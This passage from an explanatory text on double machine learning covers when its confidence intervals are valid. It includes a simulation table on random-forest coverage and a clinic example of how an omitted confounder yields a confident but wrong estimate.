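The ordinary confidence interval for θ is valid if the products are small compared with the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. It is enough for both black boxes' errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, that means errors well below about 0.1 on a scale where the noise is 1. Bradic and Zhu tested whether random forests are accurate enough. They used a close relative of the method, the doubly robust estimator, which also combines predictions of outcome and treatment, and counted how often its 95% intervals contained the true effect in simulations:

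| Number of inputs | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 6,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 89.5% | 94% |
| 20 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 200 | 18.5% | 7% | 0.1% |

The simulation with 200 inputs was simple, since only two of them affected who got the treatment. The intervals got worse as the data grew, because the standard error shrank faster than the forests' mistakes. Bradic and Zhu say the exact reasons are unknown. A researcher therefore has to check the black boxes' accuracy before trusting the interval, though the result doesn't show that double machine learning fails with other algorithms.

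The method takes a formula with an interpretable parameter and a standard error from data modelling, and flexible predictions and the separation of training cases from the cases used for the estimate from algorithmic modelling. The formula's assumption that the effect θ is the same for everybody is fairly harmless, because if the effect varies, the method estimates a weighted average that gives more weight to the kinds of people whose treatment is hardest to predict.

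The causal assumptions matter more, and no black box can check them. As in Pearl's formula, x must include every common cause of treatment and outcome and nothing that the treatment causes. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Among people with the same x, some must get the treatment and others not, or there would be no treatment residuals to learn from.

Suppose the clinic's records omit symptoms and anything related to them. The black boxes then can't predict scans or cancer, so the method returns the raw difference of 5.4 points, although the true effect is zero. The 95% interval is 5.4 ± 0.9 points with 10,000 patients and 5.4 ± 0.09 points with a million.
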